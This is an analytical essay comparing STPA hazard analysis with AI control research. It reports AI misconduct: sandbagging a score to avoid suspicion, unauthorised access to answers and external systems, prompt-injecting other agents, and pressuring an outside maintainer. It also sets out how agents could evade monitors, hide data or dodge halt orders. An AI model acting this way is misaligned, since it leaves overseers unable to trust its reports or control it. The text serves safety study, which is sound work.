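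Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success and there is no transmission effect, the covariance is 0.016 and the average success rate is 0.52, so the trait rises by about 3 points to 23%. After ten such rounds, with the success rates unchanged, it would appear in about 61% of attempts. A small advantage is enough for the trait to spread, even if the trait only occurs alongside whatever causes the success.

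*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a test of the equation on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The experimenters tracked features of the model's internal activity and kept the features' definitions fixed, which removed the transmission term from the equation. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature changed, but not with how far or how steadily it changed. This result supports the equation as a description of training, but the features were not dangerous traits.

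Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces another mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. In a separate toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. This leads to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If training covers 100 environments equally, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in 1% of attempts, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards might help in all of them.

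If the hypothesis is right, it creates a difficulty for developers, because varied training is also a standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal. This kind of selection can produce a strategic component without any planning by the model, as it did with the digital organisms that replicated slowly only when experimenters were measuring them.

### Agents that influence one another

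Companies often use several agents together, sometimes with one checking another. The check is less useful if the agents tend to fail together. Anthropic's four incidents provide little evidence about this, since each run involved a single copy of a model working alone. In the UK AISI incident, however, Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 tried to trick other AI coding assistants into unintended actions through a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted in text that an AI system will read.

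Agents could also stop being independent without any trick if one imitated another. Suppose two agents each cheat 2% of the time. If they do so independently, both cheat in 0.04% of cases. If the second cheats half the time when the first does, both cheat in 1% of cases, 25 times as often.

An agent that cheats after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed may be acting strategically, having concluded that its overseers would tolerate cheating, or it may simply be copying what it saw. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by letting agents see the overseers reject a cheat. This should deter a strategic agent, but an imitator might still copy the cheat.

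### Criticism of research on scheming

Researchers use "scheming" to mean an AI system's covert, strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025), several of them at UK AISI, compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers read human traits into animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who led one of those projects, later studied recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and concluded that Nim's teachers had prompted much of his signing. Summerfield and colleagues see similar dangers in AI research, including experiments without proper controls and language that attributes beliefs and desires to models without good reason.

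Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This looks like strategy towards an overseer, but it is a single transcript with no matching case in which the model expected no check, so we cannot tell from it how often this happens or whether the written reason caused the action. Anthropic's first account of its incidents illustrates the problem with mentalistic language, since the company treated the models' statements about a simulation as a report of what they believed.

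Other experiments answer the objection fairly well. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the effect of beliefs about the grader on behaviour, and measure it by comparing copies of a model trained on opposite claims. The result does not depend on whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. They also included invented European Union regulations as a control, to check that the late version of o3 was not simply becoming more obedient to any authority. In its replays, UK AISI likewise changed the evidence shown to the model instead of relying on one striking transcript.

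A single well-documented case can show that a behaviour is possible, which justifies listing it as a loss scenario in a hazard analysis. One case is not enough to estimate how common the behaviour is, or to call it strategic without a comparison.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research. A refusal can delay the work, but the engineers know about it.

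These results are good evidence that the tested models do not sabotage whenever they have the chance. They are weaker evidence that a model is not recognising such tests and holding back, just as a clean audit reveals little about an agent that can predict inspections. The tests would probably expose a model with faults like those of Mythos 5, which attacked in UK AISI's simulated replays as readily as it had on the real internet.

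## What have STPA analyses of untrusted AI agents found?

Analysts have found many ways for a company to lose control of an AI agent, and most of them would exist even if the agent paid no attention to who was watching. The two fullest analyses concern an AI company whose agent works on the company's own code. AI safety researchers call an agent "untrusted" if nobody has established that it is safe to rely on, even if it would never act against the company.

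### The shutdown that the company puts off

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the four steps of STPA to an agent that runs research experiments on secret code. The agent can read and change files in the company's code repository and use the web. The danger is that it sends the code to outsiders. Mylius took this setting from Korbak and colleagues, who had sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for such an agent.

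Mylius names six losses but analyses only one, the loss of intellectual property. The analysis assumes that someone has already built a threat model with 18 hazards, and Mylius lists four of them. The agent might send sensitive data out of the company, open unauthorised communication channels, hide sensitive data in output that looks harmless, or plant backdoors in the company's systems.

The control structure contains many commands, and Mylius chose four unsafe control actions to follow up. They illustrate a range of causes and are not necessarily the most serious.

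- The team that runs the safeguards delays shutting the agent down after it has tried to send code out.
- A human auditor reports that a malicious piece of work is trustworthy.
- The company resets the agent's memory, but the reset does not work.
- The agent keeps information that a reset should have removed.

Two of these are not unsafe commands by the handbook's rules. In one, the request for an audit was correct and only the answer was wrong. In the other, the reset command was correct but had no effect. Leveson and Thomas would leave both problems to step 4. Mylius probably listed them earlier because a false report from an auditor is obviously dangerous, and the table of unsafe control actions has no place for reports. An analyst could solve this by redrawing the auditor as a controller whose approval is a command.

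In the shutdown scenario, the monitoring works and the team knows that the agent has tried to send code out. But the agent is in the middle of important research that the company is under competitive pressure to finish. The team comes to believe that it can take a "controlled risk" by letting the agent complete the task under closer monitoring. The people making the decision underestimate how much harm a leak would do compared with a delay, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders and insist on a shutdown. The agent carries on, and its next attempt to send the code out succeeds. The decision also sets a precedent for overriding the shutdown rule when the business needs it.

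To prevent this loss, the company would have needed to decide beforehand who could order a shutdown and to give that person enough authority to do it over the research leaders' objections. A better monitor would not have prevented it. The scenario doesn't require a scheming agent, since an agent might have tried to post the code on a public forum to get help with a bug.

In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise have found highly suspicious.

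Because Mylius took the threat model as given, the analysis shows that analysts can work through the consequences once someone suspects the agent, but not that STPA would lead anyone to suspect it. The analysis leaves out everything before deployment, including the work of the red team, the developers who work out what a hostile agent would do and design attacks to test the safeguards. If their attacks were weaker than the agent's own, the company would have too much confidence in its safeguards, and the analysis would not reveal this. Mylius also assumed, in the list of components, that the weaker AI model used as a monitor is incapable of deception.

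Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. This conclusion rests on a comparison with Korbak and colleagues' sketch, which was easy to improve on because they never meant it to be exhaustive. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A Google pilot study provides some evidence from practice. Two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of a service, and identified defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But those defects were in ordinary software, which does not adapt to the people looking for its faults.

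### Three methods applied to a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues studied an imaginary company similar to Mylius's. Besides STPA and FRAM, they applied System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming introduced in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, a 2015 MIT thesis. Analysts use STECA early in a system's design, when they have only a description of who is supposed to control what. They check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for each safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate.

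AI companies don't publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic company, using the safety frameworks and model reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with the relevant laws. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents describe monitoring, code review and restrictions on what an agent can do at some length, and the gaps there mostly concern whether these measures are fast enough or cover enough. The documents contain much less about who sets the policies.

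Four control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the rules on which internal resources the model can use
- assessing catastrophic risk from the model's internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model in which the company has lost confidence
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, which are due within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have assigned these tasks internally. Outsiders still cannot check whether anyone is doing them.

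They also argue that the documents name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can reduce it. For example, an executive can let staff use a model temporarily before a full audit. This claim is a little too strong, because their table gives the same executive the power to restrict deployment when deciding how far to scale up. But the documents don't name anyone who can pull back a model already in use, which is the power the security staff needed in Mylius's scenario.

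For the STPA part, Carlucci and colleagues drew a much simpler structure with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent, which controls the codebase. In one of the unsafe control actions, the safety team halts the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. Their general scenarios give four explanations, and the halt command works in all of them: the company's decision procedure may be slow, the warning may sit in a queue, the warning may be buried in routine data, or automated systems may have picked up the harmful output before the halt arrived.

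Analysts who use FRAM study how a system can go wrong when everyone is doing roughly what they should. *Introduction to FRAM* attributes both failures and successes to the variability of everyday performance. In the coding example, a reviewer uses the engineer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score to decide whether to accept a change. But the score may come too late to affect the decision, because the monitor reads a session only after it has ended.

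Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns in which working safeguards become ineffective. Three come from routine work: safeguards loosen together, the agent's past work becomes the standard for its future work, and its explanations sway reviewers. The fourth occurs when the company replaces the model with a newer one. The agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitors are still calibrated to the old model. Being able to release a model internally before a full audit makes this more likely.

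To detect gradual loosening of the safeguards, they recommend that companies regularly report figures such as the time from alert to intervention, the number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to the permissions. The public would see totals, and an auditor would receive the full data in confidence. These figures would be useful even with a strategic agent because they describe the safeguards rather than the agent's conduct, so the agent could not hide an overloaded review team by behaving well.

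None of the four patterns requires a strategic agent. Carlucci and colleagues warn that FRAM assumes nobody is deliberately optimising against the controls. FRAM analysts also usually assume that machines vary little in performance, but the researchers had to abandon that assumption for an AI agent.

### Which findings depend on strategy?

The findings are easier to sort by comparing a strategic agent with one that makes mistakes, including serious ones, but behaves the same way whether or not it expects anyone to notice. Some findings apply equally to both, some are worse with the strategic agent, and a few apply only to it.

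| Finding | Agent that is only unreliable | Strategic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody clearly has the authority to pause a model in use | A clear warning may lead to no action | Much the same |
| A halt command goes to the wrong copy of the agent | The faulty copy keeps running | Much the same |
| Commercial pressure delays a shutdown | A leak may continue while managers hesitate | Worse, because the agent may act when a shutdown would be most costly |
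| The monitors are calibrated to the previous model | They miss some unfamiliar mistakes | Worse, because the agent may favour what they miss |
| Staff trust the agent because of its good record | Some errors get through | Worse, because the agent may have behaved well in order to gain that trust |
| The agent conceals data in harmless-looking output | Does not arise | Exists only in this case |
| The agent takes evasive action when it detects a halt | Does not arise | Exists only in this case |

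The last row is the only one of the 35 general scenarios in Carlucci and colleagues' list that clearly requires an agent to anticipate its controllers. Even false feedback does not require this, since a language model with no plan to mislead can report that its tests have passed when it never ran them.

Some cases are harder to classify. An agent that learned from reviewers' approval might write persuasive explanations all the time, even when nobody will read them. It would exploit the reviewers' weaknesses without being strategic in the sense used here, like the simulated robot hand that learned to appear to grasp an object.

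A company can act on the findings in the first two rows without settling whether its agent is strategic, because it needs someone with the authority to pause the model in either case. For the findings in the middle of the table, the remedy depends on whether the agent is strategic. If a new model is only unreliable, the company could reasonably recalibrate its monitors during the first few weeks of use and accept that they will miss some mistakes. If the model is strategic, those weeks could be the most dangerous, so the company would have to recalibrate the monitors before letting staff use the model.

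Few of the findings depend on strategic behaviour, but this does not show that such behaviour adds little danger, because the number of such findings depends heavily on what the analysts decided to look for. Mylius left the design of attacks to a red team outside the analysis, and FRAM excludes deliberate evasion by assumption.

### Rules that the agent does not enforce

Other researchers have used STPA to find limits that apply whatever an agent's reasons for acting. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why in an email. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent was only trying to help.

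One analysis adapted the steps of STPA to derive a requirement that an agent's emails contain no private information unless the user allows it. It then turned the requirement into a rule a program can check: an email must not include data labelled as private from its recipient. A separate program would intercept every attempt to use a tool and block those that break the rule, so the agent would not have to cooperate.

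One study tested its rules on a formal model of the agent and its tools, using software to search every possible sequence of steps up to a certain length. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent. It found none when the rules were applied, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people.

Doshi and colleagues were concerned with mistakes and outside attackers, not strategic agents. But the program blocks a forbidden email regardless of why the agent tries to send it, so the rule should also constrain a strategic agent, as long as every email goes through the program and the labels are correct. The labels are a weak point because tool suppliers would provide many of them. The researchers think a company could probably trust labels on its own tools but would need certification or another check for the rest. They had tested only a formal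 model and had not yet built the program.

They chose an agent with a narrow task because they consider it difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. This difficulty is a serious limitation for the companies in the other two analyses. It is much harder to say which changes a coding agent may make to a large codebase than to say what a calendar agent may put in an email.

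*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to another kind of AI component, control policies learned by trial and error. Analysts have to reinterpret STPA's steps for these policies because no engineer wrote their rules.

### How reliable are the findings?

Mylius analysed a hypothetical company, and Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents. Relying on documents is a particular problem for FRAM, which is meant for observing how people actually work, because documents describe how they are supposed to work. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of their four patterns occurs at a real company. They also declined to rank the dangers by likelihood or severity, because they lacked the data and did not want to imply false precision.

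The results also depend on the analysts' judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Even their own models of the company differ, with 15 controllers in the STECA model and three in the STPA model. They kept the STPA model simple on purpose, but a simpler model gives analysts fewer commands to examine.

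They also used a language model to propose loss scenarios. Mylius considers STPA's potential for automation an advantage because it could reduce the work for human experts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out hazard analyses. The dangers it identifies include a tool that does not log some of its calls to the model, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. To address these dangers, it proposes 29 principles, each linked to a specific check in the software. These checks make the process easier to audit, but a complete log would still omit any scenario the model did not propose.

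*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that people may take passing a STAMP-based analysis as proof that a system is safe, and that more detailed analyses increase this risk. A list of 250 scenarios, for example, can easily look exhaustive.

Neither analysis includes a trial of STPA against another method. Carlucci and colleagues considered several alternatives and rejected them on theoretical grounds. They objected to HAZOP partly because it assumes a clear design intent and not adversarial dynamics, but they used FRAM, which has a similar weakness. Mylius recommends that an AI company run a pilot in which one or two people apply STPA to a single threat, compare the results with the company's known risks, and record the cost. This would provide some of the missing evidence, especially if another team tried a different method on the same threat.

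The researchers also did not test their findings against real incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), incident analysis is still at an early stage in AI safety. More incidents are now available to analyze. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discusses three recent cases in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), including the UK AISI incident. It places all three at level 2 on its scale of loss of control.

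The UK AISI incident offers a rough test of both analyses, although it took place during a government evaluation, not at an AI company. Carlucci and colleagues had listed the general behaviour, an agent that executes commands beyond the scope of its task. But both analyses define losses from the company's point of view, and the maintainer whom the model tried to pressure was an outsider. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left harm to society for a separate analysis, and Mylius notes that a full STPA could include losses to other people. To cover such an incident, analysts would need to add harm to outsiders to the list of losses in step 1, because they look only for hazards that lead to a loss on that list.

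## How does AI control research differ from system safety analysis?

STPA analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to anything that might cause them, from a leaking pipe to an unclear rule. AI control researchers start from one possible cause, the AI model. Their founding premise is that safeguards should work even if the model is trying to defeat them, so they ask how much harm the model could do if it tried and whether the safeguards would keep that harm within acceptable limits.

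### An argument that leaves out the model's aims

Under this premise, the safety team doesn't need to know whether the payment agent is harmless, as long as the safeguards would contain it even if it were hostile. Inspections could not settle that question, because an agent that passes them may be harmless or may be hiding harmful behavior.

Let C be the set of all the ways the agent is able to behave, and let H(p) be the expected harm from behaviour p with the safeguards in place. The company wants to show that

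H(p) ≤ h for every p in C

where h is the most harm it will accept. The agent's aims affect which behaviour it chooses, but it can only choose from C. If the limit holds throughout C, it holds for whatever the agent does.

Nobody can check every behaviour in C, so companies use a red team to look for the most harmful ones. Suppose the red team's best attack takes $2,000 from the payment system before the safeguards stop it, and the company will accept a loss of $5,000. This is reassuring only if the agent could not find a much better attack. If it could find one worth $50,000, the argument would fail even though the company had measured the red team's attacks correctly.

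The argument therefore needs an upper bound on what the model can do, and the evidence for that bound comes largely from tests. The tests must draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. Testers may underestimate a model because they gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it did badly on purpose. So AI control researchers still have to deal with strategic behaviour, but in the form of hidden abilities instead of hidden aims. This is some progress, because developers have more ways to uncover abilities than aims. They can give the model better tools and more attempts, or train it on the task and see whether its score rises sharply.

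OpenAI set such a bound too low in 2026. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. This could have happened even if the model had hidden nothing. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing cost.

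### Four kinds of safety argument

AI control is one of several ways to argue that a model is safe to use. Developers can set out such arguments in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Korbak and colleagues sketched. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety cases come from older safety-critical industries. For AI, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguished four kinds of argument, which they expected developers to need in roughly this order as models become more powerful:

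- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- AI control: the model could not cause a catastrophe with the safeguards in place.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do serious harm but behaves as it should.
- Deference: credible AI advisers say that the model is safe.

In an inability argument, a company might say that the payment agent is not skilled enough to divert money. In an AI control argument, the company would accept that the agent has the skill but say that the safeguards would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the company would have to show that the agent would not divert money even if it could get away with it. In a deference argument, the company would accept another AI system's judgement, which would then need its own justification.

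*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability because the methods for showing it were relatively well established. The methods for the other three kinds of argument were less established, and nobody had tried them under real conditions. The paper also pointed out that models would probably be more dangerous by the time developers needed those methods.

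AI control arguments may also stop working as models improve. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that manipulates people. Its developers have to claim that it is no better at manipulation than their red team, which is difficult to justify once the model is about as good as human experts. They then have to argue that the model is trustworthy, which requires evidence about its aims. An AI control argument can therefore protect a company for a limited period, during which someone has to find better evidence about those aims.

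STPA helps developers decide what these four arguments need to cover, but it does not supply any of them. Mylius observes that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but no systematic method. Mylius argues that without one, a safety case cannot give much assurance that it has not missed a significant risk.

### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

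In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial version of this kind of argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They were moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They did not consider this sufficient, so they also examined individual routes to sabotage. They called the document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were estimating the existing risk, not claiming that it met a level set in advance.

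METR reviewed a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is weaker evidence about a model that might wait for a better opportunity.

The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims and combines several of the types of argument that Clymer and colleagues described. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

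The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Several other claims depend on this one. For example, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely, partly because it has not seen any in earlier models. That absence is reassuring only if those models could not have hidden such misalignment. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

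Another claim, closer to AI control, concerns a model that is misaligned in a wide range of situations without Anthropic knowing. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe in that case. It is more confident that it would prevent one if the misalignment appeared only in certain contexts, partly because the model would probably have to make several harmful attempts and the company would probably notice at least one.

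How strong this reason is depends on whether the model chooses its attempts. Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt. If a model makes 30 attempts and the chances are independent, monitoring has a 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, chance of catching at least one. If the model can do the same damage in a single attempt, the chance is 10%. If it also knows of a place that nobody monitors, the chance could be zero. The company can therefore rely on repeated attempts only if it has a sound estimate of how well the model can plan around the monitoring.

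Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities; they found the safeguards and alignment training less persuasive. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

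Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In the terms used by Clymer and colleagues, METR largely accepted the inability argument and had doubts about the others. This makes the conclusion less durable, because an inability argument has to be made again for each more capable model. The argument also becomes harder to make as models reach the top of the available tests, since a model that completes every task has shown only a lower bound on its abilities. According to the August commentary, this had already happened with Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research.

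In November, METR assessed the section on automated research separately, this time with extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

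### OpenAI adopts safety cases

OpenAI has been more willing to use the term "safety case". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

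Two months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described how it had introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. During research, researchers keep models in isolated environments. Once staff use a model, the company tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely. Protections against misuse become more important after release.

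Reviewing each stage separately has an advantage over a single review before release, because a model can do harm before any customer uses it, as in the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Each review still depends on an accurate estimate of the model's ability.

OpenAI's figures also show why a safety case needs to cover the whole control loop. The company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But according to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI announced in August aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. An agent could do far more damage before the alert than after the halt order, so a faster alert would help much more than a faster halt. After the alert, someone also has to decide to stop the agent, the step that went wrong in Mylius's shutdown scenario.

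### The two approaches side by side

| | STPA | AI control research |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The whole control structure, including staff, managers and regulators | Usually a model and the safeguards around it in one setting |
| Source of harm | Inadequate control, whichever parts contribute to it | Harmful actions that the model chooses |
| Role of intent | Analysts treat it as one possible cause, in step 4 | Researchers assume hostile intent, so the model's real aims do not matter |
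| Kind of evidence | Scenarios that analysts derive from a diagram, with help from experts | Tests of the model's abilities and of the safeguards against attack |
| What a favourable result means | The analysts have a remedy for every scenario they found | The worst attack that testers found stays within the accepted limit |
| What it tends to miss | How well a component could exploit a scenario that nobody found | Unclear authority, gradual weakening of safeguards, and attacks that the testers could not devise |

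A favourable result from either STPA or red-teaming depends on a search that can be incomplete. STPA analysts try to cover many kinds of danger, so a scenario they miss may be as serious as the ones they list. A red team instead tries to find the worst attack, so an attack it misses should matter less, provided the team is at least as capable as the model.

A red team may also overlook accidents. C includes blunders as well as attacks, so a safeguard that works for every behaviour in C would limit the harm from both. But people playing a hostile agent look for actions that would serve it. They are less likely to try halting the payment agent halfway through an update, which leaves the accounts inconsistent and benefits nobody. An STPA analyst finds this case by asking when a halt command would be dangerous.

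Conversely, analysts using STPA might give someone independent feedback and clear authority to halt the agent, but miss that the agent can do its damage in a single action. Testers who tried to cause that damage could discover this in an afternoon.

Researchers who assess the risk from AI models have begun to study whole companies, which brings the two approaches closer together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR wrote that assessing a company periodically seemed much more promising for misalignment than assessing a single model at its public release. An assessment tied to release dates would miss any changes between releases in an agent's permissions or the staff who oversee it.

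A wider assessment still has to establish what the models can do. It also gives reviewers more to inspect, much of which companies keep secret. The public version of Anthropic's report, for instance, did not include the examples that led METR's reviewers to doubt the company's monitoring.

### Does the adversarial premise direct attention to the wrong danger?

Some system safety researchers want more attention paid to the organisations and settings in which people use AI. Mylius cites Roel Dobbe as arguing in 2022 for applying STPA to AI safety. Heidy Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that analysts use STPA to study emergent behaviour and the safety properties that arise when parts of a system interact. These arguments for looking beyond the model do not imply that planning for a hostile model is a mistake. A company can do both, although it has a limited number of people for the work.

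It is harder to decide how much priority to give scheming models. Most of the findings in the two large STPA analyses would also apply to an agent that was merely unreliable, and Anthropic attributed its models' worst incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, not to attempts to evade oversight. A company that spent its whole safety budget on scheming models would have neglected the problems people have observed.

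An AI control researcher can reply that limits on what a model can do also work for reckless models. A model with no internet connection cannot attack a real software project, whatever its reasons. This is a good defense of safeguards of that kind, but a weaker defense of using staff time on elaborate attacks. That time might do more good if the company used it to decide who can order a shutdown.

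The AI safety researcher John Wentworth made a different objection in a 2025 essay, arguing that AI control research addresses the wrong failures. Wentworth thinks a greater danger than deliberate deception by early advanced systems is that developers will ask those systems how to make much more powerful AI safe, receive work that looks right but is not, and rely on it. This could happen even if the system were not hostile, and a safeguard against theft or sabotage would not prevent it.

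Anthropic's risk report covers models that deliberately do poor work on safety research. To protect itself from this, a company needs some way to recognise poor research, and the same checks would also catch some honest mistakes. But the checks work only if the checkers can tell good research from bad. If they cannot, AI control researchers can no longer measure harm, and STPA analysts can no longer assume that a higher level can judge a lower one once it has the right information.

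The strength of Wentworth's objection therefore depends on the task. It is weak for the payment agent, because the bank's records show whether money is missing. It is much stronger for research whose errors might go unnoticed until someone builds the next system.

According to Mylius, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped found the field of AI control, thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases because adequate security and protection against scheming are so hard to achieve. Companies might then use AI control arguments mainly to learn how large their remaining risk is.

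### Could suspicion make models less cooperative?

Treating a model as an adversary could also cause problems. A model that learns from its training data that its developers expect betrayal might become more likely to betray them. Suspicion might also make it less likely to report its own mistakes, which would leave the safety team with less feedback. Both effects are conjectures, although Anthropic's interviews with Mythos 5 suggest that what a model is told about its audience can affect how candid it is.

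The usual reply is that a precaution need not imply distrust. Banks require two signatures on large payments without accusing either employee of theft, and the rule also protects an honest employee from suspicion when money goes missing. A company can likewise deny the payment agent access to customer records and explain why, so that the agent need not believe it is under suspicion.

This reply works less well for tests. To find out what a model would do with a real opportunity to cause harm, testers often have to stage one, and the test is more informative if the model believes the opportunity is real. A model that encounters many staged situations has reason to doubt its controllers when they tell it that a situation is real. That doubt could be dangerous in an emergency, when the controllers most need the model to believe them.

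Developers can reduce this drawback by relying more on restrictions and less on staged temptations. They cannot avoid it entirely, because the upper bound in an AI control argument comes from tests. But they could measure an ability openly, by asking the model to do its best at a task and rewarding success, and use deception only for questions they cannot answer with an open test.

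## Can STPA be extended to a component that may work against its controllers?

STPA may need little extension, because analysts who study organisations already deal with components that can lie, disobey and commit sabotage. An employee can falsify a log, behave well only during an inspection or keep bad news from a manager, and employees appear in the same STPA diagrams as valves and software.

Barrett and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for choosing the method. They point out that humans and AI systems both grow instead of being assembled to a plan, depend on large neural networks that are hard to interpret, and may understand their situation and deceive others. They add that analysts have applied STPA where a weaker intelligence controls a much stronger one, as when a chief executive runs an organisation of thousands. The chief executive could not do most of the jobs and sees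 little of the work, but the organisation usually does roughly what it is told.

This comparison depends on why staff obey a chief executive, who does not outthink thousands of people. Staff have different aims, many would object to a crime, and a fraud that needs twenty people can collapse when one of them talks, as a Volkswagen employee did. A thousand copies of one AI model might not disagree with or expose one another in this way. Barrett and colleagues accept that AI deception may be different in kind because of its speed and scale, and that controlling a superintelligent AI is a different problem from running a company.

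### A cockpit door that kept the captain out

Aviation provides a test of how well safety engineers deal with a hostile human component. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, describes the flight in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016). The captain left the cockpit during the cruise, and about half a minute later the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The voice recorder picked up a request to enter, calls on the interphone, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit the ground nearly eleven minutes after the captain left.

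Airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In case the pilots collapsed, cabin crew could enter an emergency code that unlocked the door if nobody in the cockpit responded within 15 seconds. But a pilot could refuse entry with a switch, which also disabled the keypad for five minutes. A refusal showed that the pilot was conscious, but not whether the pilot was protecting the passengers or trying to kill them. According to the BEA, the rules were written on the assumption that the threat came from outside, and nobody had fully considered a threat from within.

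An analyst could easily have written in STPA that the captain does not stop a dangerous descent because the co-pilot has locked the captain out of the cockpit. But the analyst would first have had to think of a pilot as the attacker. There were precedents, including an earlier crash in which the recorder captured knocking and calls at the cockpit door while the autopilot flew the aircraft into the ground.

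The lock had also protected passengers from a pilot on a JetBlue flight in 2012, when the captain began to talk incoherently and left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain, and passengers restrained the flight's captain as he tried to get back in. An override that let any captain return would have made that flight more dangerous. The BEA considered fingerprint readers, keys and moving the door behind the toilet, but concluded that each would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit. It judged attacks from outside the cockpit to be the greater threat and recommended no change to the door.

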